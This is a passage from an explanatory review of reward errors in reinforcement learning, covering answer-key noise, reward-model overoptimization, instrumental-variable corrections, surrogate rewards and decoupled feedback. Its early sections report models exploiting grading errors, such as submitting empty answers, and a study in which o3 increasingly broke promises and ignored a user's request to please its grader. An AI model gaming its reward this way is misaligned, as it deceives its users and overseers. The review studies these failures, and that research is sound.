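Models also learn to exploit reward errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model judged answers to mathematics problems. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model being trained learned to submit empty answers. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so chance seems to have determined which ones found the error.

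Some naturally occurring reward errors do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, incomplete programming tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate tests hardly changed. The models may not have found a general way to exploit the gaps in the tests.

### Wrong answer keys

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the claim that training tolerates bad data. In an earlier experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with an answer key made entirely of its own answers that had been marked wrong, and its reported accuracy was within 5% of that achieved with correct keys. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that 8 were right. They had been marked wrong because the original key listed only one of several valid answers or the checker missed an equivalent form.

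Removing the 16.4% of the data that failed a fuller check left 12,769 problems with wrong answer keys. Training on these problems gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training with correct keys, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box worked as well as training with the wrong keys, or better. Training with random numbers as the keys left the model worse than it was before training.

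A model can easily learn wrong answers that it already tends to give. Zhu and Kang's model earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong keys than from the correct ones. These errors depend on the question and repeat every time the model sees it, whereas the random reversals in Lv and colleagues' experiment do not depend on what the model writes. Zhu and Kang argue that those reversals poorly represent a rule-based verifier, which repeats its mistakes. They also tested one of Cai and colleagues' corrections using the true error rates, and it gave no consistent improvement.

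Their most realistic test used 600 database questions with human-written answers. They found and corrected errors in 372 of these answers. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original answers than when trained on the corrected ones.

Researchers still disagree about how much harm wrong keys do. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with only 10% of the keys wrong, and argue that no level is safe. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answers, but found little harm in most settings when up to 30% were wrong. Qwen tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science, but at 50% Llama did worse, as did Qwen on graph problems. Qwen's strong results on mathematics are therefore a poor guide to other models and subjects.

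### Learned reward models

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its score as the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when a language model optimises such a score too far. A fixed "gold" reward model, used in place of people, labelled the training data for a second, "proxy" reward model. As the language model optimised the proxy score, that score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell.

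For a model that picks the best of n answers according to the proxy, the gold score follows

d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original models, and α and β are constants for a given proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10. Reinforcement learning produces a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets.

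*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the earlier work found no explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Lv and colleagues varied the amount of data to produce reward models with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%, then compared the resulting language models in pairs. The language model trained with the 85% reward model had a net win rate only 4% above the one trained with the 75% model, but the one trained with the 65% model was clearly worse. As with verifiers, accuracy on a fixed set of answers can miss errors that later emerge in training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 43% of a model's gain in reward disappeared when its answers were rephrased, which means that much of the gain came from wording.

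### Models that follow the grader

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when its developers want something else. This is hard to detect, because the model behaves normally whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to finish a coding task.

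They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, o3 also increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Its choices between other parties changed comparatively little, so it had not just become more responsive to the documents. In a separate test, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for versions that had learned to cheat on tests for reward.

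A model that follows its grader may not need random sampling to find grading errors, because it can act on information or guesses about how its answers are graded. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose as a striking example, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The late version of o3 deliberately ignored the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

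## How can an instrument recover the true reward?

An instrument is a variable that shifts the action but is unrelated to the error in the reward. An analyst can separate the action's effect from errors that accompany the action by using only the changes in the action that come from the instrument.

Della Vecchia and Basu (2023), in *Stochastic Online Instrumental Variable Regression*, give the example of a restaurant owner who wants to know how prices affect sales. During a festival the owner raises prices, and people buy more anyway. If nobody records the festivals, customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The cost of ingredients also affects prices but is unrelated to festivals, so it can be used as an instrument.

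Suppose each $1 increase in price causes the loss of one sale, and a festival adds two sales. The owner charges $2 more during festivals and $2 more when ingredients are expensive. All four combinations of festival status and ingredient cost are equally common.

| Ingredients | Festival | Price | Sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap | No | $10 | 14 |
| Cheap | Yes | $12 | 14 |
| Expensive | No | $12 | 12 |
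| Expensive | Yes | $14 | 12 |

A straight line fitted to all four points has a slope of −0.5, which is half the true effect. Between days with cheap ingredients and days with expensive ones, the average price rises from $11 to $13 and average sales fall from 14 to 12, which gives the correct estimate of −2/2 = −1. Festivals fall on half the days in each group, so their effect cancels out.

Ignoring costs, an owner who relied on the slope of −0.5 would charge $19 and bring in only $114 a day. With the correct slope, the owner would charge $12.50 and bring in $156 a day.

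*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this kind of ratio the Wald estimator, and uses it for an action and an instrument that each have two values. For an instrument Z with any number of values, an action A and a reward that is linear in A, the ratio becomes

Cov(Z,R) / Cov(Z,A) = true slope + Cov(Z,ε) / Cov(Z,A)

The last term is the estimate's bias, and it disappears if the instrument is uncorrelated with the error. The instrument must also be correlated with the action, or the formula divides by zero.

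*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists three conditions for a valid instrument: it is independent of the hidden causes, it affects the action, and it has no direct effect on the outcome. Ingredient costs would fail the first condition if festivals made ingredients scarce, the second if the owner ignored costs when setting prices, and the third if expensive ingredients made the food better. The owner can check from the records whether costs affect prices. The other two conditions are harder to check because they concern causes that nobody recorded.

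### Two-stage least squares

Economists usually apply instruments through two-stage least squares. The first stage regresses the action on the instrument, which gives a predicted price of $11 for days with cheap ingredients and $13 for the others. The second stage regresses sales on the predicted price instead of the actual one, which gives a slope of −1. The festivals don't influence the predicted price, because ingredient costs are unrelated to them.

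The method also works with several actions or features at once, but it needs at least one instrument for each variable correlated with the error. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis, 2025) points out that this requirement is restrictive when a treatment is as complicated as a patient's path through a hospital. The usual response is to compress the treatment into a few numbers first, but the paper shows that this can bring back bias if the compression ignores the instruments.

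Two-stage least squares converges on the correct answer as data accumulate, but it is biased in finite samples. The instrument is always slightly correlated with the hidden causes by chance, so the predicted action is too. Using many instruments increases the bias. With as many instruments as days of data, the first stage would reproduce every price exactly, and the second stage would return the original estimate of −0.5.

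Weak instruments, which barely affect the action, also magnify small violations of the other conditions. Suppose sales are 0.1 higher on days with expensive ingredients for some unrelated reason. If the owner adds $2 on those days, the estimate is off by 0.1/2 = 0.05. If the owner adds only 20 cents, it is off by 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, as much as without an instrument.

The stroke study from South Korea, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), used each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants as an instrument for treatment in 6,458 patients with atrial fibrillation. A statistical test gave strong evidence that treatment was correlated with hidden causes of the outcome (p < 0.001). But the test is reliable only if the instrument is valid, and it may not be, because hospitals that prescribe more anticoagulants may also give better care in other ways or receive different patients. The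 registry covers only 20 hospitals, so if each has a single rate, the instrument has at most 20 different values.

### IV-Q-learning

In Q-learning with linear features, a biased reward shifts the learned weights θ through the term E[εφ], the average product of the measurement error ε and the features φ. Li and colleagues remove this term by changing the direction of the weight updates.

Their algorithm, IV-Q-learning, runs both stages of the regression at the same time, with one small update to each after every step. (In practice, the agent can average the updates over small batches of steps.) For the first stage, the agent learns a matrix M that predicts the features φ(s,a) from a list of instruments Z:

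M ← M + α₁ ( φ(s,a) − MZ ) Zᵀ

For the second stage, it updates the weights as in ordinary Q-learning, but multiplies by the predicted features MZ instead of the actual ones:

θ ← θ + α₂ [ R + γ · max over a′ of φ(s′,a′)ᵀθ − φ(s,a)ᵀθ ] · MZ

α₁ and α₂ are learning rates. The measurement error inside R now contributes M · E[εZ] on average, and this is zero if the instruments are uncorrelated with the error. The process then settles where ordinary Q-learning would have settled with unbiased rewards.

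The restaurant shows how this works for γ = 0, with a constant and the price as features. Averaged over festivals, the correct line is sales = 25 − price. On festival days sales are 1 above this line, and on other days they are 1 below it. An agent that starts with the correct line and uses the ordinary update multiplies these errors by the actual prices, for an average of

(−10 + 12 − 12 + 14)/4 = 1

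so it moves away from the correct slope. With the predicted prices, the average is

(−11 + 11 − 13 + 13)/4 = 0

and it stays where it is.

The agent needs an instrument for each feature that involves the action. In the platform model, the features are 1, s, a, sa, s² and a². If z is an instrument for a, then sz and z² can serve as instruments for sa and a². The remaining features, 1, s and s², can be their own instruments as long as the state is unrelated to the error.

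In a task with several steps, the instrument must also not affect the next state except through the current state and action. Suppose expensive ingredients also make customers less likely to return, which lowers the value of the next state by 3 whatever the price. With γ = 0.9, the target of the update falls by 2.7 on days when ingredients are expensive. The agent attributes this fall to the $2 difference in price, so it overestimates the harm of each extra dollar by 1.35. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the same requirement for methods that use instruments to learn how actions change the state.

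Li and colleagues suggest that earlier states and actions can sometimes serve as instruments, because they are correlated with the current ones. The correlation weakens as the agent uses states and actions from further back. Adding more of these variables strengthens the prediction but brings back the problem of too many instruments.

(The formal assumption in their paper is stronger than the derivation requires. It says that the product of the error and each instrument averages zero for every state and action. One of their instruments is a constant, so taken literally this would rule out reward bias altogether. The derivation needs only the overall average of each product to be zero, and in a task that never ends, a constant error does no harm.)

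### The limit on the discount factor

The proof that IV-Q-learning converges requires the discount factor to be small enough. Let x be the current error in the weights. The condition is that for every possible x,

γ² · E[ max over a′ of (φ(s′,a′)ᵀx)² ] < E[ (xᵀMZ)² ]

by some margin. The left side measures how strongly errors in the weights feed back into the update through the estimated value of the next state. The right side measures how strongly the update corrects them. Weak instruments make the right side smaller, because the predicted features then vary less than the actual ones.

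Suppose the only feature has mean zero and the same variance under the best next action as it has now. If the instruments explain half of that variance, the condition becomes γ² < 0.5, so γ must be below about 0.71. If they explain a tenth, γ must be below about 0.32. The algorithm may still converge above these limits, but the proof does not guarantee it.

The condition is easier to meet if the data come from a policy close to the best one. IV-Q-learning gathers its data with a fixed policy, so that policy can't move closer to the best one during learning. Li and colleagues therefore also adapt actor-critic learning, in which the agent keeps changing its policy. One part of the program, the critic, estimates the Q-values of the current policy, and another, the actor, shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. In the instrument version, the critic multiplies its updates by MZ,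 and the actor's updates stay the same. The main condition for convergence no longer involves γ, but the critic must learn much faster than the actor.

### Simulations

Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on a version of the platform model, with 10,000 steps per run. The true reward is sa − a². The action is the sum of two random components, A₁ and A₂, and the recorded reward exceeds the true reward by 0.8A₂² on average. The agent observes A₁ and builds its instruments from it. At the start, the average action is either 0.6s, close to the best policy, or 0.8s, further away. IV-Q-learning keeps its starting policy throughout.

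The table shows the results for s = 1, where the best action is 0.575 with γ = 0.85 and 0.593 with γ = 0.95. "Typical error" is the root mean square error, and "coverage" is how often a 95% confidence interval contained the best action.

| γ and initial policy | IV-Q-learning: bias | Typical error | Coverage | IV actor-critic: bias | Typical error | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
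| 0.85, close | −0.001 | 0.017 | 99.2% | −0.003 | 0.026 | 96.8% |
| 0.85, far | 0.004 | 0.037 | 97.0% | 0.001 | 0.026 | 97.2% |
| 0.95, close | 0.015 | 0.050 | 93.8% | 0.006 | 0.068 | 96.6% |
| 0.95, far | 0.050 | 0.116 | 72.0% | 0.018 | 0.071 | 96.0% |

IV-Q-learning did well except in the last row, where its coverage ranged from 65% to 74% across the three states tested. The actor-critic version was reliable throughout. Plain IV-Q-learning would have needed about 400,000 steps to converge, so the experimenters sped it up by rescaling its updates with a matrix they had estimated beforehand.

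A third method estimated the reward with instruments and then reweighted the data to evaluate other policies. Its typical errors ranged from 0.062 to 0.150, because it multiplies probability ratios over many steps, as the AI Clinician's evaluation did.

Li and colleagues report no run without the instruments, so their results don't show how much the correction helped. The model is simple enough to work this out. A₁ and A₂ vary equally, so when an action is above or below its average, half of the deviation comes from A₂ on average. If the average action is ms, the reward bias is therefore

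b(s,a) = 0.2(a − ms)² + 0.032

Solving the model with this bias added to the true reward gives the policy that ordinary Q-learning would approach, assuming it converges.

| γ and initial policy | Error of ordinary Q-learning in the long run, at s = 1 | Typical error of IV-Q-learning after 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85, close | −0.006 | 0.017 |
| 0.85, far | −0.051 | 0.037 |
| 0.95, close | −0.002 | 0.050 |
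| 0.95, far | −0.046 | 0.116 |

The typical error of IV-Q-learning is smaller than the bias it removes only in the second row. Ordinary Q-learning would also have some random error, and longer runs favor IV-Q-learning because they reduce random error but not bias. The bias is tiny when the initial policy is close to the best one, because the measurement error is then symmetric around a nearly optimal action.

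Ordinary actor-critic should converge to the correct policy here without any instruments. A₂ has the same distribution whatever the policy's average action, so it adds 0.064 to the average reward under every policy the actor can choose. This constant doesn't change which policy is best, and by symmetry it doesn't change the actor's average update either. The simulations are therefore good evidence that the instrument-based algorithms work as the theory predicts, but weak evidence that learning would be worse without them.

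### Is an instrument different from exploration?

Li and colleagues call the roles of instruments and exploration "fundamentally distinct". They say an exploring agent deliberately tries actions that look inferior, whereas an instrument disturbs the process that generates the data. In their simulation, however, the instruments come from the agent's random choices.

The restaurant owner could do the same without knowing ingredient costs by flipping a coin each morning and adding $2 to the price if it lands heads. The results would look like the earlier table, with heads and tails in place of expensive and cheap ingredients. Comparing heads days with tails days would give −1, while a regression of sales on price would still give −0.5 because it also uses the price changes that come from festivals.

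Exploration can supply an instrument if the agent records the random part of each action and learns only from that part. A standard agent instead pools all its data, including actions whose errors come from how it chose them.

A coin flip works as an instrument only if the measurement error is unrelated to the outcome of the flip. On the delivery platform, an extra unit of incentive truly earned 2 but raised the recorded result by 2.5. If a coin flip adds one unit on some days, the instrument also gives 2.5, because riders respond to the incentive in the same way whether or not a coin decided it.

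The opening example in the paper has this problem, because its error is βA², which depends on the whole action. Suppose the platform explores as before, by adding a random amount ν to the incentive θS, but now records ν and uses Sν as the instrument for SA. With σ² for the variance of ν and m for the average of S², its estimate of θ\* is

θ\* + β · Cov(Sν, A²) / Cov(Sν, SA) = θ\* + β · 2θmσ² / (mσ²) = θ\* + 2βθ

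Ordinary regression without exploration had a bias of βθ, so the instrument doubles the bias. The results below use the same values as before, θ\* = 0.25 and β = 0.3.

| | Ordinary regression, no exploration | Random part as the instrument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate of θ\* from data at θ = 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.400 |
| Slope of the policy after many rounds | 0.357 | 0.625 |
| True reward of that policy (best possible: 0.031) | 0.026 | −0.039 |

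The instrument leads the platform to the same policy as unlimited exploration did, the one that is best for the recorded reward.

No instrument, random or not, can reveal an error that depends only on the state and the action, for the same reason that exploration can't. A particular estimate can still be right by luck, as happens here when θ = 0, because increases and decreases in the incentive then produce equal errors. Li and colleagues present their method as the remedy for this example, but they test it in a simulation that replaces the error βA² with one that depends on A₂ alone.

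The platform would have a usable instrument if riders could game only part of their pay. For example, one bonus could depend on delivery times measured by satellite, which riders can't falsify, and another on customer ratings. The platform could randomise the delivery bonus and use it as the instrument, because the error would depend only on the ratings bonus. It would have to assume that a unit of either bonus has the same true effect, and that a larger delivery bonus doesn't make riders care less about their ratings.

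### Random price shocks

Randomisation works well as an instrument when the error comes from the seller's own model. *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification* (Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2019) studies a shop that sets prices based on features such as the type of product and the state of the economy. Demand falls linearly as the price rises, but depends on the features in a more complicated way than the shop assumes. All the sales figures are correct, but both the model's errors and the shop's prices depend on the features, so the prices are correlated with the errors.

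The method adds a small random shock to the price that currently looks best. A computer generates the shock, so it can't be correlated with the model's errors, and the shop uses it as an instrument for the price. The shop learns more about demand from larger shocks, but smaller ones keep the price closer to the one that looks best, so the method adjusts their size to balance the two.

The shop's regret after T periods grows in proportion to √T, so its average loss per period shrinks towards zero. No method can achieve slower growth in this setting. Regret is measured against the best model of the form the shop assumes, which may be worse than the true best. If the shop must choose from a fixed list of prices, the bound grows as T^(2/3) instead.

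Nambiar and colleagues also ran simulations based on three years of transactions from a chain of department stores. Their method earned 8–20% more revenue on average than methods that ignore the correlation. The simulations used a demand model fitted to the transactions instead of real customers, so no shop charged the randomised prices.

Using an instrument is a disadvantage when there is no bias to remove. In a separate set of simulations, Nambiar and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation. The method with price shocks estimated the effect of price at between −0.90 and −0.94 in every setting, while ordinary regression gave −0.50 where the correlation was strongest and −0.86 where there was none. Without any correlation, though, ordinary regression had lower regret because it uses all the variation in price, not just the shocks.

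### Instruments in bandit problems

Two other methods combine instruments with upper confidence bounds for contextual bandits, where choices don't affect later contexts. *Causal Bandits* (Zhang, Chen and Singh, 2022) considers a platform that recommends products. Sellers set prices by anticipating demand that the platform can't observe, so price is correlated with the error in the platform's predictions.

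Their algorithm, BanditIV, estimates both stages of the regression in every round and keeps a range of plausible values for each. It then picks the option that would be best under the most favorable combination of these values. A variant, ε-BanditIV, sometimes picks at random, for example with probability √(log t / t) in round t, which is about 8% in round 1,000. The regret of both algorithms grows in proportion to k√T, up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of instruments and T is the number of rounds. The random choices increase the regret somewhat, but they ensure that the estimated coefficients converge to the true ones. In 1,000 simulated runs, the 95% confidence intervals of ε-BanditIV contained the true coefficient about 94% of the time.

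Della Vecchia and Basu developed a similar algorithm, OFUL-IV, based on the standard bandit method OFUL. Its regret grows in proportion to √(d₁d₂T), up to logarithmic factors, where d₁ is the number of features and d₂ the number of instruments. When d₁ and d₂ are equal, this matches the regret of OFUL on data where the features and the error are uncorrelated.

Zhang and colleagues compared BanditIV with OFUL and Thompson sampling over 2,000 rounds, with 50 options in each round. Both versions of BanditIV had less regret and more accurate coefficients, especially when the correlation was strong. They also tested the methods on records of online advertising auctions, where a hidden change in demand can affect both the bids and the sales. At the end of this test, the coefficient errors of OFUL and Thompson sampling were still about three times as large as those of BanditIV. The instrument in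 this test was artificial. Political advertising might provide a real one, since it displaces commercial ads without directly affecting the revenue they generate, but the test used no data on it.

The lower regret depends on how Zhang and colleagues define reward, which is to count only the part that the instruments predict. In their hardest simulation, an option whose hidden demand is one unit above average brings in 3 more units of recorded reward, and the regret calculation leaves those 3 units out. This is correct if they are measurement error. In the product example they are real sales, and a platform that only chooses which products to show, at prices already set by the sellers, should want them. For that platform, a high price is useful evidence of high demand. The instrument's estimate is the right one for a seller who sets the price, because raising the price would not create the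 demand that usually accompanies high prices.

### Share repurchases

Li and colleagues also applied IV-Q-learning to companies' real decisions about buying back their own shares. The state is earnings per share, the action is the amount spent on a repurchase as a fraction of the company's market value, and the true reward is the value the company creates in that period. The observed reward is the company's stock return over the five days around an earnings announcement, adjusted for overall market movement. This return is a noisy measure of the value created because it also reflects investors' mood.

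The instrument relies on companies whose earnings per share would land just below or just above analysts' forecasts. Which side a company lands on is largely luck, but companies just below are more likely to buy back shares. For example, a company about to report $2.99 per share against a forecast of $3.00 can buy back some shares, which spreads the same earnings over fewer shares and raises the figure to $3.00.

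The data cover 5,666 repurchases by 1,195 companies from 1996 to 2020. The average repurchase was 1.5% of market value (median 0.9%), while the learned policy would have averaged 3.4% (median 3.3%). The learned policy hardly varied with earnings.

Li and colleagues call this gap reinforcement bias, but it measures only how far the companies' behaviour is from the model's recommendation. To measure the effect of biased rewards, they would have needed to run Q-learning on the same data without the instrument and compare the two policies. They would also have needed evidence that companies choose their repurchases by learning from short-term stock returns. Companies may spend less than the model recommends because they need the cash, or because of taxes or their managers' private interests, both of which the paper mentions as influences on repurchases.

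The analysis of which companies have the largest gaps doesn't settle this either. Companies with more experience of repurchases were slightly closer to the learned policy, but older companies were further from it. These regressions explain only 1–2% of the variation in the size of the gap. Under reinforcement bias, repeated rounds of learning should leave a company stuck at the wrong policy, so it's unclear why experience alone would bring it closer to the learned policy.

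There is also reason to doubt the recommended 0.034. A near miss can affect the observed reward directly, because investors may sell the stock when a company misses its target, whether or not it bought back shares. Li and colleagues attribute such price drops to pessimism rather than to the company's prospects. That pessimism is part of the measurement error, so the instrument may be correlated with the error it is supposed to avoid.

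The model includes the repurchase a, its square a² and the product of a and earnings, so it needs three instruments. The first is the near miss, a yes-or-no variable, and the other two are its products with earnings and with earnings squared. If near misses changed repurchases in the same way at every level of earnings, the data could not separate the effect of a from the effect of a², and both are needed to find the best repurchase amount.

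In a simplified one-period version of the problem, the F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, was 12.19, only slightly above the common weak-instrument threshold of 10. It doesn't show whether the instruments can separate a from a². With 5,666 cases, it also suggests that near misses explain less than 1% of the variation in repurchases. With so little explained, the guarantee of convergence is very unlikely to hold at the study's discount factor of 0.95. The algorithm probably converged anyway, because Li and colleagues got nearly the same policy when they checked it by solving the equations directly. But their confidence intervals rely on the same theory as the guarantee.

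## What can be done without an instrument?

Without an instrument, an agent can still correct for biased rewards if its designers know something else about the errors. The designers may know how often errors occur or that faulty states are rare, or they may be able to check some rewards independently. If the records are confounded, they may be able to bound how far hidden causes could have shifted the results.

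### Known error rates

Suppose a verifier gives a mark of 1 to 90% of right results and to 20% of wrong ones. Wang and colleagues replace its marks with two other numbers, x for every 1 and y for every 0, so that the average is correct for both kinds of result:

right results: 0.9x + 0.1y = 1

wrong results: 0.2x + 0.8y = 0

The solution is x = 1.14 and y = −0.29. In terms of the verifier's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR),

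x = (1 − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

y = −FPR / (TPR − FPR)

Wang and colleagues call these numbers surrogate rewards. Each one is wrong, but they average to the true reward, so Q-learning converges on the correct Q-values. They also add noise. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, the surrogates would be 5.5 and −4.5.

With two reward levels, the correction only shifts and rescales the recorded rewards, so it doesn't change which of two one-step actions looks better if TPR exceeds FPR. With three levels, it can change the ranking. Suppose a sensor records true rewards of 0 and 1 correctly but records a true 2 as 0 60% of the time. An action that always earns 2 then has an average reading of 0.8 and looks worse than an action that always earns 1. Counting every reading of 2 as 5 corrects the average, because 0.4 × 5 = 2.

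The correction also matters when episodes vary in length. In CartPole, a game in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, every step earns +1 for up to 200 steps. Wang and colleagues changed some of these rewards to −1. With 70% changed, the average recorded reward is −0.4 per step, so the agent maximizes its recorded reward by letting the pole fall. A deep Q-network scored 17 when trained on these rewards and 186 when trained on surrogate rewards. With 30% changed, the average is still positive, and the network scored about the same with and without the correction (175 and 173).

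They also trained agents on five Atari games with PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm. The table shows how much the correction raised the total score.

| Error rate | Known error rates | Estimated error rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 70% | 85% |
| 30% | 120% | 81% |
| 70% | 757% | 649% |

The results behind these averages differ widely between games. At an error rate of 30%, with estimated rates, Carnival alone accounts for about 70% of the improvement, and scores in two games were slightly or clearly worse with the correction than without it.

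### Estimating the error rates

Designers rarely know the error rates in advance. Wang and colleagues' agent estimates them by collecting many reward readings for each state and action and treating the most common reading as the true reward. If nine of ten readings for a state and action are 1 and the other is 0, the agent takes 1 to be the true reward and counts one error in ten.

This works only if the true reward for a given state and action never varies. If an action gets a mark of 1 in 62% of tries, its true success rate could be 62% with a perfect verifier or 60% with the verifier above. Majority voting also fails if most readings are wrong. In CartPole with 70% of rewards changed, the vote would pick −1, so voting alone can't explain why the network scored 189 there with estimated rates. A consistent fault is worse still, because a sensor that always shows 1 in the shower produces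 a unanimous vote and an estimated error rate of zero.

Another option is to compare several imperfect measurements, as *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) does for data labelled by AI. A simple case shows why this can work. Three checkers mark the same results, each is right more than half the time, and each is equally likely to err on right and wrong results. If their errors are independent, two checkers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree with probability

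1/2 + 2(p₁ − 1/2)(p₂ − 1/2)

Three checkers give three such equations with three unknowns. Agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% can only come from accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, so we can work out each checker's accuracy without knowing which results were right.

The equations can give wrong estimates if the checkers' errors are not independent. Suppose two of the checkers are copies of the same program and are 70% accurate, while the third is 80% accurate. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third checker 62% of the time. The equations then give an accuracy of 100% for the copies and 62% for the third checker, even though the third is the most accurate.

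*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) avoids this problem by estimating the error rates from a small set of examples with true labels. It uses one pair of rates for all questions and leaves question-specific rates to future work.

### When the error rates vary

Correcting with average rates can make matters worse if errors cluster. If a verifier's false positive rate for some type of wrong answer is f, the average surrogate reward for that type is

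(f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the earlier example of a verifier that always accepts one type of wrong answer, that type received 0.1 more reward than right answers. After the correction, it receives 1.14 and right answers receive 1.0, so the gap widens to 0.14.

In language model training, the correction may have no effect. Hou points out that GRPO's advantages stay the same if one adds a constant to all the marks in a group or multiplies them by a positive number. Surrogate rewards change the marks only in these two ways. Marks of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 1.14, −0.29, −0.29 and −0.29, but the advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58. This holds even if the rates differ between questions, because GRPO only compares answers to the same question. Gupta and Joshi explain that a variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With that variant, these surrogates would make every advantage 1.43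 times as large, much like a higher learning rate.

The errors that distort training most depend on what the answer contains, and a single pair of error rates can't describe them, so a correction for GRPO has to do more than replace marks with surrogates. Zhu and Kang similarly criticize existing corrections for assuming that errors are independent and that their rates can be estimated accurately.

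### Errors in the recorded state

The recorded state can be wrong even when the reward is right. In *Online Learning in Bandits with Predicted Context*, Guo, Xu and Murphy (2024) give the example of a phone app that helps people quit smoking. The app bases its decisions on whether the user is stressed, but it can only predict stress from sensor data. The user's response depends on their real stress level, so errors in the prediction cause errors in the model of the reward.

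Suppose the true state x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and an action earns a reward of x. The sensor adds or subtracts 1 at random, so its four equally likely readings are 2, 0, 0 and −2. A regression of reward on reading gives

average of (reading × reward) / average of (reading²) = 1/2

which is half the true slope. The sensor's noise has added 1 to the average squared reading. Statisticians have long known the remedy, which is to subtract the noise variance from the denominator. This gives 1/(2 − 1) = 1, the correct slope.

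That remedy fails if the agent uses the readings to choose its actions. Suppose it takes this action 90% of the time when the reading is 2 and 10% of the time otherwise. High readings are then overrepresented among the tries, and so are upward errors, so the standard remedy gives a slope of 0.71 instead of 1. Before applying the remedy, Guo and colleagues weight each try by the inverse of the agent's probability of taking that action at that reading. This restores the original mix of errors and, in the example, returns the slope to 1.

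The method needs exploration because an agent that never took the action at low readings would have no data from those readings to reweight. With a suitable amount of exploration, the method's regret over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The regret grows in proportion to √T when measured against a policy that must itself keep exploring at a fixed rate.

The sensor's errors must average zero, and their variance must be known or estimable. The errors must also be too small to change which action looks best to an agent that knows the reward function. Guo and colleagues give an example where the true state is 0.2 or −0.2, the best action depends on its sign, and the reading has the wrong sign 40% of the time. Even an agent with a perfect model of the rewards would then choose the wrong action in 40% of rounds.

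In one artificial environment, the method's average regret was 0.21 per round, compared with 0.39 for the standard remedy, 0.72 for an upper confidence bound agent and 0.77 for Thompson sampling. A second set of simulations used data from HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity. When the rewards were as noisy as in the real HeartSteps study, the upper confidence bound agent beat the new method at two of the three levels of sensor noise. The runs lasted only 2,500 steps, so the extra variance from reweighting probably increased regret more than removing the bias reduced it.

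### Checking a reward from another state

None of these corrections helps with a sensor that is stuck at its maximum, because its readings contain no information about the true reward, so the agent needs another source. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another state. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how useful it is to stand in the shower.

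In their model, an agent in state s receives a reading of the reward in some randomly chosen state s′, or a blank if it can't observe s′ from there. Readings taken in a corrupt state may be false, and readings taken anywhere else are true. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can determine the reward of s′ in either of two cases:

- it can observe s′ from a state that is known to be safe
- it can observe s′ from more than 2q states.

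The second condition works by majority vote. For example, if at most two states are corrupt, five observers are enough, because at least three of them give the true reward.

Their two-state example shows how much this adds. An ordinary agent that observed 0 in the first state and 1 in the second could never determine the true rewards, even knowing that at most one state was corrupt. Suppose instead that the agent can observe both rewards from both states, and gets 0 and 1 each time. If the true rewards were anything else, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent knows that they are 0 and 1. Each state has only two observers here, which is not more than 2q, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the two observers had disagreed, the agent could not have told which one was right.

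Everitt and colleagues prove that, with decoupled feedback, an agent that moves at random learns every true reward in a finite expected time. They also prove that the regret per step shrinks to zero for an agent that maximises expected true reward. Without decoupled feedback, that agent's regret per step could stay near its maximum forever. The proof's upper bound on the expected learning time is extremely loose. For a grid of 25 tiles with five actions, it is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps.

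Some kinds of feedback meet the conditions more easily than others. A supervisor can evaluate any situation while the robot is back in the lab, where its sensors are known to work. Stories about what people value can describe almost any state, and the agent can come across them in many places. Watching a person's actions gives less protection, because those actions mainly reveal the value of nearby states.

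Everitt and colleagues give an example in which an agent always sees a person trying to stay in one state, but the person ends up leaving half the time. The person may want to stay and often fail, or may want to leave and often fail, while a fault in that state makes the agent misread every attempt. The agent can't distinguish these possibilities without other information about the person's preferences.

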